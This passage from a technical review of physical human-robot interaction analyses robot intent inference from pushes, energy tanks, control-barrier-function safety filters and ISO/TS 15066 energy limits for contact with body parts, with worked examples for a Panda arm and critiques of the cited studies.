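where $\varepsilon$ sets the speed of adaptation. The part with $\dot{x}-\dot{x}_d$ measures whether the person is moving the arm towards task 1 or task 2. The other part pushes the belief away from one half, so the robot doesn't stay undecided and small disturbances don't change its task.

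Suppose the two tasks move the arm in opposite directions at 0.1 m/s and the robot is fully committed to task 2. Its belief in task 1 starts to rise once the person slows the arm below 0.05 m/s. If the person stops the arm and holds it there, both beliefs drift towards one half and the arm stops pushing. After the person lets go, a small disturbance can determine which task the robot performs.

Khoramshahi and Billard prove that the beliefs converge on the right task if the person moves the arm exactly as that task requires and the tasks are different enough. For two tasks of equal speed, a switch is guaranteed if their directions differ by more than 60 degrees. They also prove that once the person has let go, a belief in a task that is above one half grows to 1 and the arm settles into that task, provided that the arm tracks the desired velocity perfectly and the other tasks' influence is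 bounded.

They do not prove stability while the person is touching the arm. They assume that contact with a person makes the system more passive, although a person who pushes on purpose supplies energy. They also do not bound the energy a switch can add.

Tests on a KUKA arm used four tasks: two kinds of polishing, pressing down on an object, and retreating. The arm's belief in a new task took about one second to rise from 5 to 95 percent. The arm resisted the person until that belief passed 50 percent, then began to help. A second robot, an arm on a mobile base, helped a person carry heavy objects and place them on shelves. Switching tasks on this robot took longer and required more effort.

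Slowing the robot down for safety makes it slower to recognise what the person wants. Its beliefs change at a rate proportional to the square of the speeds involved, so at half speed a switch takes four times as long. Raising $\varepsilon$ makes switching faster again but also makes the robot more sensitive to noise.

An earlier method from the same group modifies one stored task instead of choosing among several. In *From Human Physical Interaction To Online Motion Adaptation Using Parameterized Dynamical Systems* (Khoramshahi, Laurens and colleagues, 2018), a push moves, stretches or rotates a polishing pattern, or shifts the place where the arm picks up an object. The robot adapts only when the outside force exceeds 10 newtons, so it doesn't learn from friction. The experiments capped speed at 0.2 m/s, which would be too fast for the Panda near a face. Khoramshahi and colleagues assume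 the modified pattern remains stable and do not prove it for every change a person might make.

### Losing passivity as confidence rises

When a person and a robot carry an object together, the robot may not have a list of possible goals. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation*, estimate the goal from the object's motion, without a force sensor. Their software keeps many guesses about the goal and how quickly the person wants to approach it, and favours those that match recent movement. In one direction, the robot's assisting force is

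$$F_r=-c\lambda\,(\dot{x}+ae)$$

where $e$ is the displacement from the estimated goal, $a$ sets how quickly the approach speed grows with distance, and $\lambda$ is a damping gain. The confidence $c$ runs from 0 to 1. At zero, the robot only supports the weight of the object and its own arm, so the person leads. At one, it drives towards the goal.

The formula describes a damper and a spring of stiffness $c\lambda a$, so rising confidence stiffens the spring and adds energy. With $S$ again the stored energy and $F$ the person's force, the balance is

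$$\dot{S}=F\dot{x}-c\lambda\dot{x}^2+\tfrac12\dot{c}\,\lambda a e^2$$

The robot is therefore passive only while

$$\dot{c}\le\frac{2c\,\dot{x}^2}{a e^2}$$

Shao and colleagues give the same passivity condition, but their formula for tuning the rate of confidence reverses the inequality. At zero confidence the right-hand side is zero, so the robot cannot begin to take over without losing passivity unless it is already at the goal.

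If the object moves at exactly the estimated speed, the condition becomes $\dot{c}\le 2ac$. If $a$ is 0.5 per second, the middle of the paper's range, and confidence rises at the paper's maximum of 0.41 per second, passivity returns after about one second. Shao and colleagues recorded a 0.75-second loss of passivity in one trial. They consider this acceptable because a confident robot should take the lead.

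They show that the added energy is bounded, but only when the person applies no force. Their derivation also treats the estimated goal as fixed, although the software updates it 20 times a second. With their highest gain of 85 newton-seconds per metre and a goal half a metre away, the bound is 5.3 joules, over 80 times the Panda's limit for a free collision with a face. The bound overstates the danger because damping absorbs most of the energy. An arm that starts from rest cannot exceed the desired speed, which is 0.25 m/s at that distance. That is still too fast near a face, so the designer has to cap the desired speed as well.

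Shao and colleagues also expect confidence to fall when the robot hits something, which would soften the arm. In their formula, confidence changes at a rate of 0.41 minus the difference between the actual and desired speeds. If the speeds are in metres per second, holding the arm still when its desired speed is 0.25 m/s would not reduce confidence. The arm would keep pushing with about 21 newtons until the software revised its estimate of the goal.

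In the experiments, three people and a KUKA arm carried a 4.5-kilogram load to 20 goals with each of four controllers. The new method took 17 percent less time than admittance control and required 20 percent less force on average. It was also 8 percent faster than Khoramshahi and Billard's task switching, but required 57 percent more force. In that comparison, task switching had the correct goal among its stored tasks and used a force sensor on the person's handle. Three people are too few to show how the new method would perform more generally.

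### Teaching a repeated motion under a power limit

Dalle Vedove, Lamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Passivity-Based Variable Impedance Controller for Incremental Learning of Periodic Interactive Tasks*, let a person teach a wiping motion while the robot is working. The person takes hold of the arm and repeats the new motion until the robot continues by itself. An autonomy level $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the requested stiffness:

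$$K=K_{\min}+\gamma^2(K_{\text{auto}}-K_{\min})$$

In the experiment, the arm's translational stiffness was 1 newton per metre during teaching and 600 when the robot worked alone. The autonomy level rises when the arm follows the learned motion closely. It falls when the tracking error is large or energy flows quickly into the tank, because the software uses these signals to infer that someone is moving the arm. The person can feel the arm stiffen as the robot takes over.

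An optimizer chooses the actual stiffness in each control cycle, balancing the requested stiffness against a target force of 5 newtons on the surface. It must keep at least 0.1 joules in the tank, draw no more than 1.1 watts for changes of position, and limit the force to 40 newtons along each axis. Together, these constraints keep changes in stiffness passive whatever motion the person teaches.

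The guarantee has gaps, however. Dalle Vedove and colleagues leave the energy from the plan's own motion out of their passivity condition, as Dinc and colleagues do. The force limit applies to the virtual spring and damper, not to the peak force of a collision. It also applies to each axis separately, so a diagonal force could reach 69 newtons, slightly above the limit for a face.

A person who wants to correct a wiping robot may begin by lifting the sponge off the table. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* warns that a force controller can then generate a lot of kinetic energy before its energy tank runs low. The power limit helps, but with a force of 5 newtons it only takes effect above 0.22 m/s.

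The robot learned flat wiping motions in about 20 seconds, or four to five repetitions. Motions that tilted the tool took longer. The robot, a UR5e, accepts only position commands, so software had to imitate compliance, which made the tool harder to turn by hand. Dalle Vedove and colleagues tested the method as a proof of concept, without a user study. Each new demonstration erased the previous one.

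### When the robot infers the wrong objective

In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a person wanted the robot arm to carry a cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. When the robot updated all its weights, it also learned to carry the cup closer to the person, who then had to undo the mistake. The person made corrections in an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated one weight at a time.

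An accidental pull can therefore teach a robot to come closer to somebody. Updating one weight at a time makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because if the sideways pull changes the features more than the downward push does, the robot learns only the sideways part. A minimum distance from people belongs in the safety envelope, where no push can change it, rather than in a weight that the robot updates when pushed.

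The robot also makes mistakes when it has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose someone pushes the arm sideways to keep the mug away from a laptop, but the robot only has features for height and tilt. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, the robot learns to carry the mug lower but still passes over the laptop. Losey and colleagues assume the robot has all the relevant features, and their studies used only two or three, all easy for people to understand.

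Stored tasks narrow the range of errors because the robot can only pick the wrong task from a list. Khoramshahi and Billard saw it do so when people let go too early, thinking the robot had already understood. They blame the user more than the algorithm and suggest that the robot announce its current task by voice or on a display. They also propose adding a stored task with zero velocity, so that a person could stop the arm by holding it still. The arm would stay stopped if the belief in that task passed one half before the person let go.

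A robot that learns from contact also has to distinguish a correction from a collision. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system in which people can adapt a robot's movements by pushing it, among other methods. Software detects deliberate pushes using small energy tanks, one for each direction, and turns those pushes into new points on the path. While this detection is on, the system disables the robot's collision stop, which would interrupt every correction. The robot loses this protection when people are most likely to touch it. A fixed lower layer would have to replace the collision stop with limits that still allow contact.

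If the arm hits someone by accident, treating the contact as a correction can help, because the force on the arm usually points away from the person. In Losey and colleagues' method, this doesn't work at the end of the path, because a push bends the path but doesn't move its start or goal. If the arm lowers a mug onto a hand resting at the goal, the plan will still end at the table however hard the person pushes up.

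## Putting a safety filter beneath a changing objective

A robot that misreads a push will pursue the wrong objective with whatever force and speed its planner commands. A *safety filter* sits below the planner and changes each proposed command only as much as needed to keep the robot inside the safety envelope. An energy tank limits how much energy the controller may use, whereas a filter can directly limit the arm's position, its distance from a person or the energy it carries.

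### The barrier condition

The filter needs a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For a limit on kinetic energy, $h$ is the limit minus the arm's current kinetic energy. The tutorial *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents these functions as the safety counterpart of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a target.

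At every moment, the filter enforces

$$\dot{h}\ge-\gamma h$$

where the barrier gain $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks with $h$ and reaches zero at the boundary. Outside the set, the right-hand side is positive, so the robot has to move back towards safety.

To choose a command, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

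$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot{h}(u)\ge-\gamma h$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the proposed command, which passes through unchanged if it already meets the condition. For an energy limit, the motor forces enter $\dot{h}$ linearly, so a computer can solve the problem 1,000 times a second.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Multiplying $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiating gives

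$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\gamma t}\right)=(\dot{h}+\gamma h)\,e^{\gamma t}\ge 0$$

and therefore

$$h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

If the robot starts inside the safe set, $h$ never becomes negative. Neither line contains the proposed command $u_{\text{nom}}$, so the result holds for any planner, policy or instruction, including a policy designed to break the limit.

*Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (Califano, Logmans and Roozing, 2024) states the theorem for controllers whose commands vary continuously with the robot's state, but a new objective can make the command jump. The argument still holds because a jump in force doesn't make the arm's position or speed jump, so $h$ stays continuous, and the inequality holds before and after the switch. The function $h$ must stay the same, however, so a task that changes the limit needs separate treatment.

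### An energy filter for one arm

Take the Panda arm near a face, with an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms and the limit of 0.064 joules for a free collision. With $K$ for kinetic energy and $u$ for the motor force in the direction of motion, the barrier function is $h=0.064-K$. Without friction or a person's push, $K$ rises at the rate $uv$, so the condition becomes

$$uv\le\gamma\,(0.064-K)$$

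At 0.10 m/s the arm carries 0.028 joules, which is 0.036 joules below the limit. With a gain of 10 per second, the motors may add at most 0.36 watts, or 3.6 newtons at that speed. If the target of a 500 newton-per-metre spring has just jumped by 20 centimetres, the controller may command nearly 100 newtons, which the filter reduces to 3.6.

| Speed (m/s) | Energy (J) | Power the motors may add (W) | Permitted force (N) |
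|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.57 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 0.14 | 0.054 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 0.152 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.111 | −0.47 | −2.3 |

Above 0.152 m/s the arm is over its limit, and the filter makes the motors brake.

In the first row, a slow arm may still push with 64 newtons, and at a standstill the condition permits any force. An energy filter therefore needs a separate force limit, as an energy tank does. *ContactRL* (2025) nevertheless relies on a kinetic-energy barrier beneath a learned policy to keep contact force below 50 newtons. Even for an impact, the right energy limit depends on what the arm hits. By the formula for clamped contact, a 50-newton limit corresponds to 0.017 joules for a trapped face but 0.125 joules for tissue with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre.

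Califano, Logmans and Roozing tested an energy filter on a real Panda arm, using the kinetic energy of the whole arm. This is never less than the energy associated with the effective mass in any one direction, so the filter is conservative. When they moved the target back and forth by 40 centimetres, the arm reached 2.3 joules without the filter and stayed below the limit of 1 joule with it. Lower gains kept the arm further from the limit because the filter intervened earlier. The filter used no information about the controller above it. However, 1 joule is far too much near a face, so the test supports the method but not that limit.

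### A push the filter does not know about

A person who pushes the arm in its direction of travel adds energy that the condition above leaves out. Califano, Logmans and Roozing prove that if the arm settles at a constant energy while the filter is braking it, the excess over the limit is

$$K-K_{\max}=\frac{P_{\text{ext}}}{\gamma}$$

where $P_{\text{ext}}$ is the power of the push. For a steady push of 10 newtons on the example arm, $P_{\text{ext}}$ is $10v$, and solving for the speed gives 0.42 m/s. The arm then carries 0.48 joules, 7.5 times its limit, even though the filter is braking with 10 newtons. It gets most of the way to that speed in about half a second.

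Raising the gain to 50 per second reduces the final speed to 0.19 m/s and the energy to 0.10 joules. But a higher gain lets the arm run closer to its limit before the filter intervenes, so the motor torque must then change faster.

In a test with simulated pushes of constant power, the measured excess closely followed the formula at six gains between 5 and 50. The team also pushed the arm by hand, with an energy limit of 0.3 joules and a gain of 50. The filter reduced the excess but did not prevent it. Adding an estimate of the hand's force to the condition brought the energy close to the limit. The energy still exceeded the limit briefly, which Califano, Logmans and Roozing attribute to the poor quality of the force estimate.

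### When the model, sensors or timing are wrong

The filter calculates energy from a model of the arm. If the arm picks up a 1-kilogram load that the model doesn't include, the arm has 0.076 joules of energy when the filter calculates 0.064.

*Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin for such errors. The controller estimates the acceleration that its model does not account for and tightens the permitted range of accelerations accordingly. The designer needs to know in advance how fast the error can change. If the margin is too large, no acceleration is permitted.

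Errors in the measured speed matter even more, because energy grows with the square of speed. If the measured speed is 10 percent too low, the arm can carry 23 percent more energy than the limit. Califano, Logmans and Roozing reduced noise by capping the velocity reading's rate of change at 20 percent above the joints' documented acceleration limits. Unlike averaging, this adds no delay.

The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a computer holds each command until the next update. When the arm is at rest, the energy condition allows the full 100 newtons produced by the jump in the target. If the computer holds this force for 20 milliseconds, the arm reaches 0.36 m/s and 0.36 joules before the filter runs again. With an update every millisecond, the arm gains only 0.018 m/s before the next update.

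A discrete-time barrier function, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) define it in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, avoids this problem by looking one step ahead:

$$h_{k+1}\ge\alpha h_k,\qquad 0\le\alpha<1$$

With 20-millisecond steps and $\alpha=0.8$, which roughly matches a gain of 10 per second, the filter would permit only 19 newtons in the first step.

### When the motors cannot obey

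Even a correct command helps only if the motors carry it out. In another of Califano, Logmans and Roozing's tests, the Panda pulled on a string with 50 newtons, which stored about 6.25 joules in its virtual spring. When they released the string, the unfiltered arm reached about 1.7 joules of kinetic energy. With a gain of 50, the filtered arm briefly exceeded its limit because the motors could not follow the rapid change in torque. With lower gains, it stayed well below the limit.

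Many filters command velocities and leave the torques to an inner controller, which introduces tracking error. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds a margin for this error to the filter. The margin is based on the inner controller's measured response and stays fixed, so it protects the robot only while tracking is no worse than it was during that measurement.

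Position limits require more from the motors than energy limits do. Suppose a filter keeps a gripper off a table by limiting its downward speed, per second, to 10 times the remaining distance. A gripper descending at 0.25 m/s then has to start slowing down 2.5 cm above the table, with an initial deceleration of 2.5 m/s². For an effective mass of 5.545 kg, this takes 14 N of braking force. If the motors have less than that to spare, the speed limit falls faster than the gripper can slow down.

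Lawan and colleagues therefore combine position and speed in one barrier function for each joint. In its simplest form, for a joint at angle $q$ moving towards its limit, the function is

$$h=1-\left(\frac{q}{q_{\max}}\right)^2-\frac{\dot{q}}{\dot{q}_{\max}}$$

At 80 percent of its range, the joint may approach its position limit at no more than 36 percent of its maximum speed. If a large push means the controller can't satisfy both this condition and the torque limits, it keeps the condition and exceeds the torque limits by as little as possible. When those limits are the most the motors can deliver, the motors can't produce the extra torque, and the joint may overrun its position limit. The theorem therefore covers only pushes for which the controller can satisfy both.

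The controller tracks how close the robot is to this point by calculating the largest force it could withstand in each direction along three axes and taking the smallest of the six values. A diagonal push can bring the robot to this point with less force, in the worst case 58 percent of that value.

### When no command satisfies every limit

Safety limits can also conflict with each other. If a person leans towards the arm at 0.2 m/s and a filter enforces a minimum distance, the arm eventually has to retreat at 0.2 m/s, but the energy limit allows only 0.15 m/s. No command satisfies both limits, so the optimization has no solution, and the designer has to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

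*Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that ranks its rules by priority and solves one optimization problem for each level. Lower levels may use only the freedom that higher levels leave. The controller always enforces joint limits, torque limits and collision avoidance. Below these, the designer can rank the energy limit above or below the behaviour that the person feels at the handle. If the energy limit ranks lower, the controller may raise it by a variable amount $\delta$, which it keeps as small as possible.

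Luo and colleagues tested this on a Panda robot arm whose target jumped by 20 centimetres. An ordinary filter kept the energy within its limit but noticeably changed the force at the handle. When the handle's behaviour ranked first, the force stayed exactly as the impedance controller specified. The arm adjusted its spare joint motion to save energy but still exceeded the energy limit. In a second test, software applied an oscillating force of 25 newtons, and the arm stayed within the limit when energy ranked first.

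Luo and colleagues defend the flexible ranking by arguing that exact energy limits are hard to determine and a brief excess may be tolerable. Near a person's face, a brief excess is as hard to accept as the temporary violations that ultimate passivity allows. Even the binding rules can conflict, so Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the operator away from situations where they do, for example through a virtual-reality headset.

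### Corrections that add energy

The arm needs 0.11 joules to retreat from the person at 0.2 m/s, and the motors have to supply that energy. A filter can therefore add energy, so placing one beneath a passive controller may destroy passivity.

Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, derive how much power the correction adds. For one direction of motion, with momentum $p=mv$, their formula becomes

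$$P_{\text{safe}}=-\frac{v}{\partial h/\partial p}\,\Psi,\qquad\Psi=\dot{h}(u_{\text{nom}})+\gamma h$$

where $\Psi$ is negative whenever the filter intervenes. If moving faster brings the arm closer to the limit, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is negative and the correction acts as a damper. A limit on kinetic energy always has this property. The filter then removes exactly the power by which the proposal exceeds the condition, so a passive controller remains passive without an energy tank.

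Other barrier functions make the filter add energy to the system. In one simulation, a barrier set a minimum for the total energy of a double pendulum with friction. The filter replaced the energy that friction removed, and the pendulum settled into a steady swing. This could be useful for walking robots, but a robot arm could keep delivering energy to a person holding it.

### Constrained passive interaction control

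Zhang, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Constrained Passive Interaction Control*, accept that a controller cannot always stay passive. They start from a passive controller that follows a field of desired velocities and damps other motion. An optimizer then chooses the motor torques that come closest to producing this controller's force while avoiding joint limits, collisions between parts of the arm or with outside objects, and singularities, which are postures where the arm cannot move in some direction.

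All four depend on position, which motor torque affects only through acceleration. The filter therefore uses a condition on the second derivative:

$$\ddot{h}\ge-k_1h-k_2\dot{h}$$

With suitable constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, this also keeps $h$ from becoming negative. For collisions, $h$ comes from neural networks that learned the boundary between safe and unsafe postures from samples, so the guarantee is only as accurate as the boundary they learned.

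The arm is passive as long as the optimizer can reproduce the passive controller's force exactly. When a constraint prevents this, the constraint takes priority. Only the joint-limit and self-collision constraints are strict. The optimizer may relax the other two for a penalty, so the robot protects itself more strictly than it protects a person nearby. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to Asimov's third law, which tells a robot to protect its own existence but ranks below the law that protects people.

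They ran four simulations of a Franka Research 3 arm:

- With a target inside the arm's own body, two of its links collided without the filter and stayed apart with it.
- With a ball in its path, the arm kept clear of the ball. It also avoided a ball in a variation where a sideways force of 10 newtons acted for the first 0.8 seconds.
- When the target drew the arm towards a singularity, the filter held a measure of its freedom to move at about 0.11, just above the minimum of 0.1.
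- With all four constraints active, the arm satisfied them and reached its target, but to save computing time, the filter checked only the last link for collisions with the ball.

On the real arm, Zhang and colleagues tested only joint limits and self-collision. A person pushed the arm, which yielded without hitting itself. They reported the force of the push and the margin to self-collision, but not the energy returned to the person, so the results do not test passivity directly. The optimizer ran about 200 times a second beneath a controller that ran 1,000 times a second, so the controller used each solution for about five steps. The optimization also lacks limits on torque, contact force and energy, which a robot that touches people would need.

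### Energy-based barriers and predictive filters

An *energy-based barrier function* handles a position limit without the second derivative. If $d$ is the distance to a fixed boundary, it takes the form

$$h=\beta d-K$$

The constant $\beta$ is measured in newtons and can be understood as the assumed braking force. With $\beta=10$ newtons, an arm 5 millimetres from the boundary may carry at most 0.05 joules of kinetic energy, which is what 10 newtons can remove over that distance. A designer can therefore match $\beta$ to the force the motors can supply. *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers* shows that corrections from this kind of barrier only remove energy, so they preserve passivity.

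For the same reason, it cannot make a stationary arm retreat from an approaching hand. At zero speed, the motor force has no immediate effect on $h$, and the condition may have no solution. Zanella and colleagues cite a 2021 controller by Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas that adapts this kind of barrier to avoid ill-posed cases during physical contact with people. The controller also remains passive.

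Finding a valid barrier function is often the hardest part. Nakamura and colleagues describe an alternative called *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which computes the largest set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with ten values per variable would have 100 trillion points. Neural networks can approximate the result, but without a formal guarantee.

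Nakamura and colleagues trained such a network for an arm that picks up an open bag using camera images. An earlier filter, which switched abruptly to a safe policy when it predicted a spill, also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. Their smoother filter raised the share of successful pickups without spills from 38 to 80 percent.

A *predictive safety filter* replaces the barrier function with a short simulation at every step. It accepts a proposal only if the robot could still reach a known safe state afterwards, such as a standstill. Otherwise it follows the last backup plan that passed the check. If the motors can brake with 20 newtons, the 5.545-kilogram arm can stop from 0.25 m/s within 9 millimetres. The filter could therefore let the arm approach the table at that speed until it is just over 9 millimetres away, while the speed rule with a gain of 10 starts slowing it at 2.5 centimetres.

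This takes more computation, and the filter has to predict the person's movements as well as the robot's. Braking takes about 0.07 seconds. In that time, a hand moving towards the arm at 1 m/s covers 7 centimetres, so to stop before contact, the arm would have to start braking when the hand is almost 8 centimetres away.

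## Recomputing the limits when the task changes them

A safety filter keeps the robot within limits its designer chose, but the right limits depend on the task. Suppose the arm has put the mug down and somebody asks it to slice a lemon, then to hold a glass to a person's lips. Without new limits, the filter would keep enforcing the mug's limits while the arm held a knife or moved towards a face.

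### Four ways a new task changes the limit

The speed limit depends on the robot's effective mass, the shape of the part that touches the person, the body part it touches and whether that body part can recoil. A new objective can change all four. The table shows examples for the Panda arm, starting from the standard's effective mass of 5.545 kilograms.

| What the new task brings | Contact | Old limit (m/s) | New limit (m/s) |
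|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-kilogram load | Trapped face | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A sharp edge instead of a blunt surface | Trapped hand | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| A path near the face instead of the chest | Free collision | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| A surface that can trap the hand | Hand | 1.4 | 0.22 |

The limit for the sharp edge is 0.02 joules, from a table that Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues compiled for their own controller in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Their limits for sharp tools and trapped hands come from *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), which used pig dew claws in 351 tests and chicken drumsticks in 117 to represent human hands.

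Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, warn that the standard's limits come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed objects. They swung a weighted pendulum at pig feet that could recoil, using a wedge, an edge and a thin metal sheet at two glancing angles. The 1,080 impacts caused 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. With the heavier of two simulated human arms, the skin stayed intact up to 0.78 joules for the edge, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. The edge result is uncertain because the weakest impacts in the study already carried about 0.7 joules. They recommend basing limits on head-on impacts, which did more damage.

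Sharp-tool limits and blunt limits are hard to combine because they are based on different kinds of harm. For a hand that can recoil, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.49 joules from a blunt surface but 2.0 joules from a wedge. The blunt limit comes from the standard, which aims to prevent pain, while the wedge limit marks the onset of skin damage in dead tissue. Applied literally, these limits would let a robot speed up after picking up a wedge, so the lower of the two should apply.

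### Judging the application, not the robot

The 2025 edition of ISO's standard for industrial robot applications reflects this dependence on the task. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative (ISO, 2025). An application includes the robot, its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. ISO notes that similar applications can carry different risks, since a small load such as a hot metal bolt can be harmful and a large one such as a box of paper tissues harmless. According to Manufacturing Dive, the revised US standard also defines safety at the level of the application.

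You can read the definition in two ways for a robot that picks its own next task. If the task program is one sequence of movements, every new task creates a new application, and somebody has to validate it before the robot starts. If the task program is the software that chooses between tasks, one validation could be enough, but it would have to cover every tool, load and location the software might choose.

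The second reading is more practical if the integrator, the company that sets up the robot, restricts those choices. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) lists the robot's defined intended use as part of the application. Nelson Shea works for the manufacturer Universal Robots and led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066. An integrator could define the intended use as a list of permitted tools, a maximum load and a region the arm may not leave, but "do whatever the person asks" would be too broad to validate.

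Like ISO/TS 15066, the standard does not cover a robot that carries mugs in somebody's home.

### Slowing from the chest limit to the face limit

Even if the robot knows its new limit, it needs time to slow down. Zanella and colleagues give the Panda average speed limits of 1.55 m/s for a free collision with the chest and 0.22 m/s for one with the face. These are higher than the limits in the table above because they are based on the arm's exact effective mass.

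Suppose the arm is moving at the chest limit when a person bends down and puts their face in its path. For the same effective mass, the arm's kinetic energy has to fall by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.546}{0.217}\right)^2\approx 51$$

If the arm can brake at 5 m/s², which takes 28 newtons for an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms, the time and distance needed are

$$t=\frac{1.546-0.217}{5}\approx 0.27\ \text{s},\qquad d=\frac{1.546^2-0.217^2}{2\times 5}\approx 0.23\ \text{m}$$

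If the face is 10 centimetres away when the limit changes, the arm will hit it at about 1.2 m/s, with about 30 times the permitted energy. With an extra 3 kilograms in the gripper and the same braking force, the braking distance grows to 36 centimetres.

The person may also be moving. Thumm and colleagues assume, following a machine-safety standard, that a body part can approach at up to 1.6 m/s. At that speed, it covers another 43 centimetres in 0.27 seconds. The arm would have to start braking when the face is about 66 centimetres away, or earlier if the sensors are slow, so the controller has to account for the tighter limit before it applies.

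Switching the limit inside a safety filter does not solve this, because the barrier function $h=K_{\max}-K$ jumps from positive to negative and the filter's guarantee lapses until the arm has slowed down. With a barrier gain of 10 per second and an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms, the arm's energy takes about 0.6 seconds to come within 10 percent of the new limit.

To keep the guarantee, the designer can lower the limit gradually before the arm reaches the face. The limit's own rate of change then enters the filter's condition:

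$$uv\le\gamma\,(K_{\max}-K)+\dot{K}_{\max}$$

While the limit is falling, the last term is negative and the filter starts braking early. This works only if the limit falls no faster than the motors can slow the arm.

### An energy tank with a movable floor

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi designed a controller that switches between energy limits as the nearest body part changes. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, they connect the arm to an energy tank so that the arm's kinetic energy $H$ and the tank's energy $T$ always add up to the same total. If the tank may not fall below a floor $\varepsilon$, then

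$$H(t)\le H(0)+T(0)-\varepsilon$$

To enforce a limit $H_i$ for body part $i$, the controller sets the floor to

$$\varepsilon_i=H(0)+T(0)-H_i$$

A higher floor leaves less of the tank's energy available, which lowers the limit. At every step, an optimizer scales down the requested force just enough to keep the tank's energy above the floor. It changes only the size of the force, so the arm keeps pushing in the intended direction.

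The controller also adjusts the tank when a person pushes the arm. If the push adds 0.3 joules to the arm, the controller deducts 0.3 joules from the tank, leaving less energy for the motors. If the tank is already at its minimum, a virtual damper removes the push's power. When the person slows the arm down, the controller adds the energy the arm has lost to the tank.

This last rule prevents a light touch from stalling the robot, but it also means that the robot is no longer passive towards the person. The rule refills the tank with whatever energy the arm delivers while pushing someone, so the arm can keep delivering energy indefinitely. The limit on the arm's kinetic energy still holds at every moment. But the controller tracks energy only by adding up flows, so errors in the measured force of the push accumulate.

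Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi tested the controller in a simulation of a seven-joint KUKA arm moving freely between two positions. At first, the nearest body part was the chest, with a limit of 1.6 joules. The tank started at 5.0 joules with a floor of 3.4. When the shoulders became the nearest body part, the limit rose to 2.5 joules and the floor dropped to 2.5. The arm stayed within both energy limits and at times moved faster than the corresponding speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s. Late in the movement it slowed below 0.37 m/s because the motion of its other joints had used up the energy allowance.

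The comparison with the speed limits is uneven because they use the chest and shoulder force limits for clamped contact, while the energy limits correspond to the doubled forces for brief impacts. If the speed limits also used the doubled forces, they would be 0.58 and 0.74 m/s, so much of the apparent gain may come from this mismatch.

The simulation also tested only a switch to a looser limit. If the arm carries the full 1.6 joules when the limit drops to 0.028 joules for a trapped face, the floor rises to 4.97 joules while the tank holds 3.4. To meet the constraint, the motors would have to remove 1.57 joules within a one-millisecond control step, which takes about 1,570 watts. Setting the force to zero satisfies the constraint only while the tank is above its floor, although the paper argues that it always does. Here, zero force would leave the arm coasting towards the face.

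The controller can therefore switch safely to a tighter limit only if the arm is already below it. A designer could raise the floor gradually, starting early, as with the filter. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi leave a formal proof for switching and tests on a real robot to future work.

### One worst-case envelope

The simplest way to avoid switching limits is to assume the worst case at all times, which holds the Panda to the limit for a trapped face, about 0.10 m/s. Zanella and colleagues say that many small and medium-sized companies prefer such simple setups to paying for sensors that track people.

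A later task may be more dangerous than the worst case the designer planned for. At 0.10 m/s, the Panda has 0.028 joules of kinetic energy, which is acceptable for a blunt contact with a trapped face but exceeds the 0.02-joule limit for a sharp edge on a trapped hand. If the task also adds a 3-kilogram load, the speed limit for the edge drops to 0.07 m/s. A fixed envelope therefore needs a fixed list of tools and loads, or the robot may pick up something that makes the envelope unsafe.

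### Pre-approved envelopes

An integrator can instead approve several envelopes in advance and let the robot switch between them. Universal Robots, for example, already lets integrators set separate "normal" and "reduced" limits on joint position, speed, force and other quantities. The reduced limits all take effect together when the robot is near a virtual plane in the workspace or when an electrical input goes low. A broken wire would normally act as a low signal, so the robot would slow down.

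According to Universal Robots' *Table 1a*, the robot reaches its reduced limits within 500 milliseconds of the input, or within 2 centimetres of the plane. An arm that slows evenly from 1.55 to 0.22 m/s over half a second covers 44 centimetres, almost twice the distance in the braking example. Slowing by the same amount within 2 centimetres would require braking at about 59 m/s², so the arm has to approach the plane more slowly. Universal Robots also says that somebody has to validate all the values for the application.

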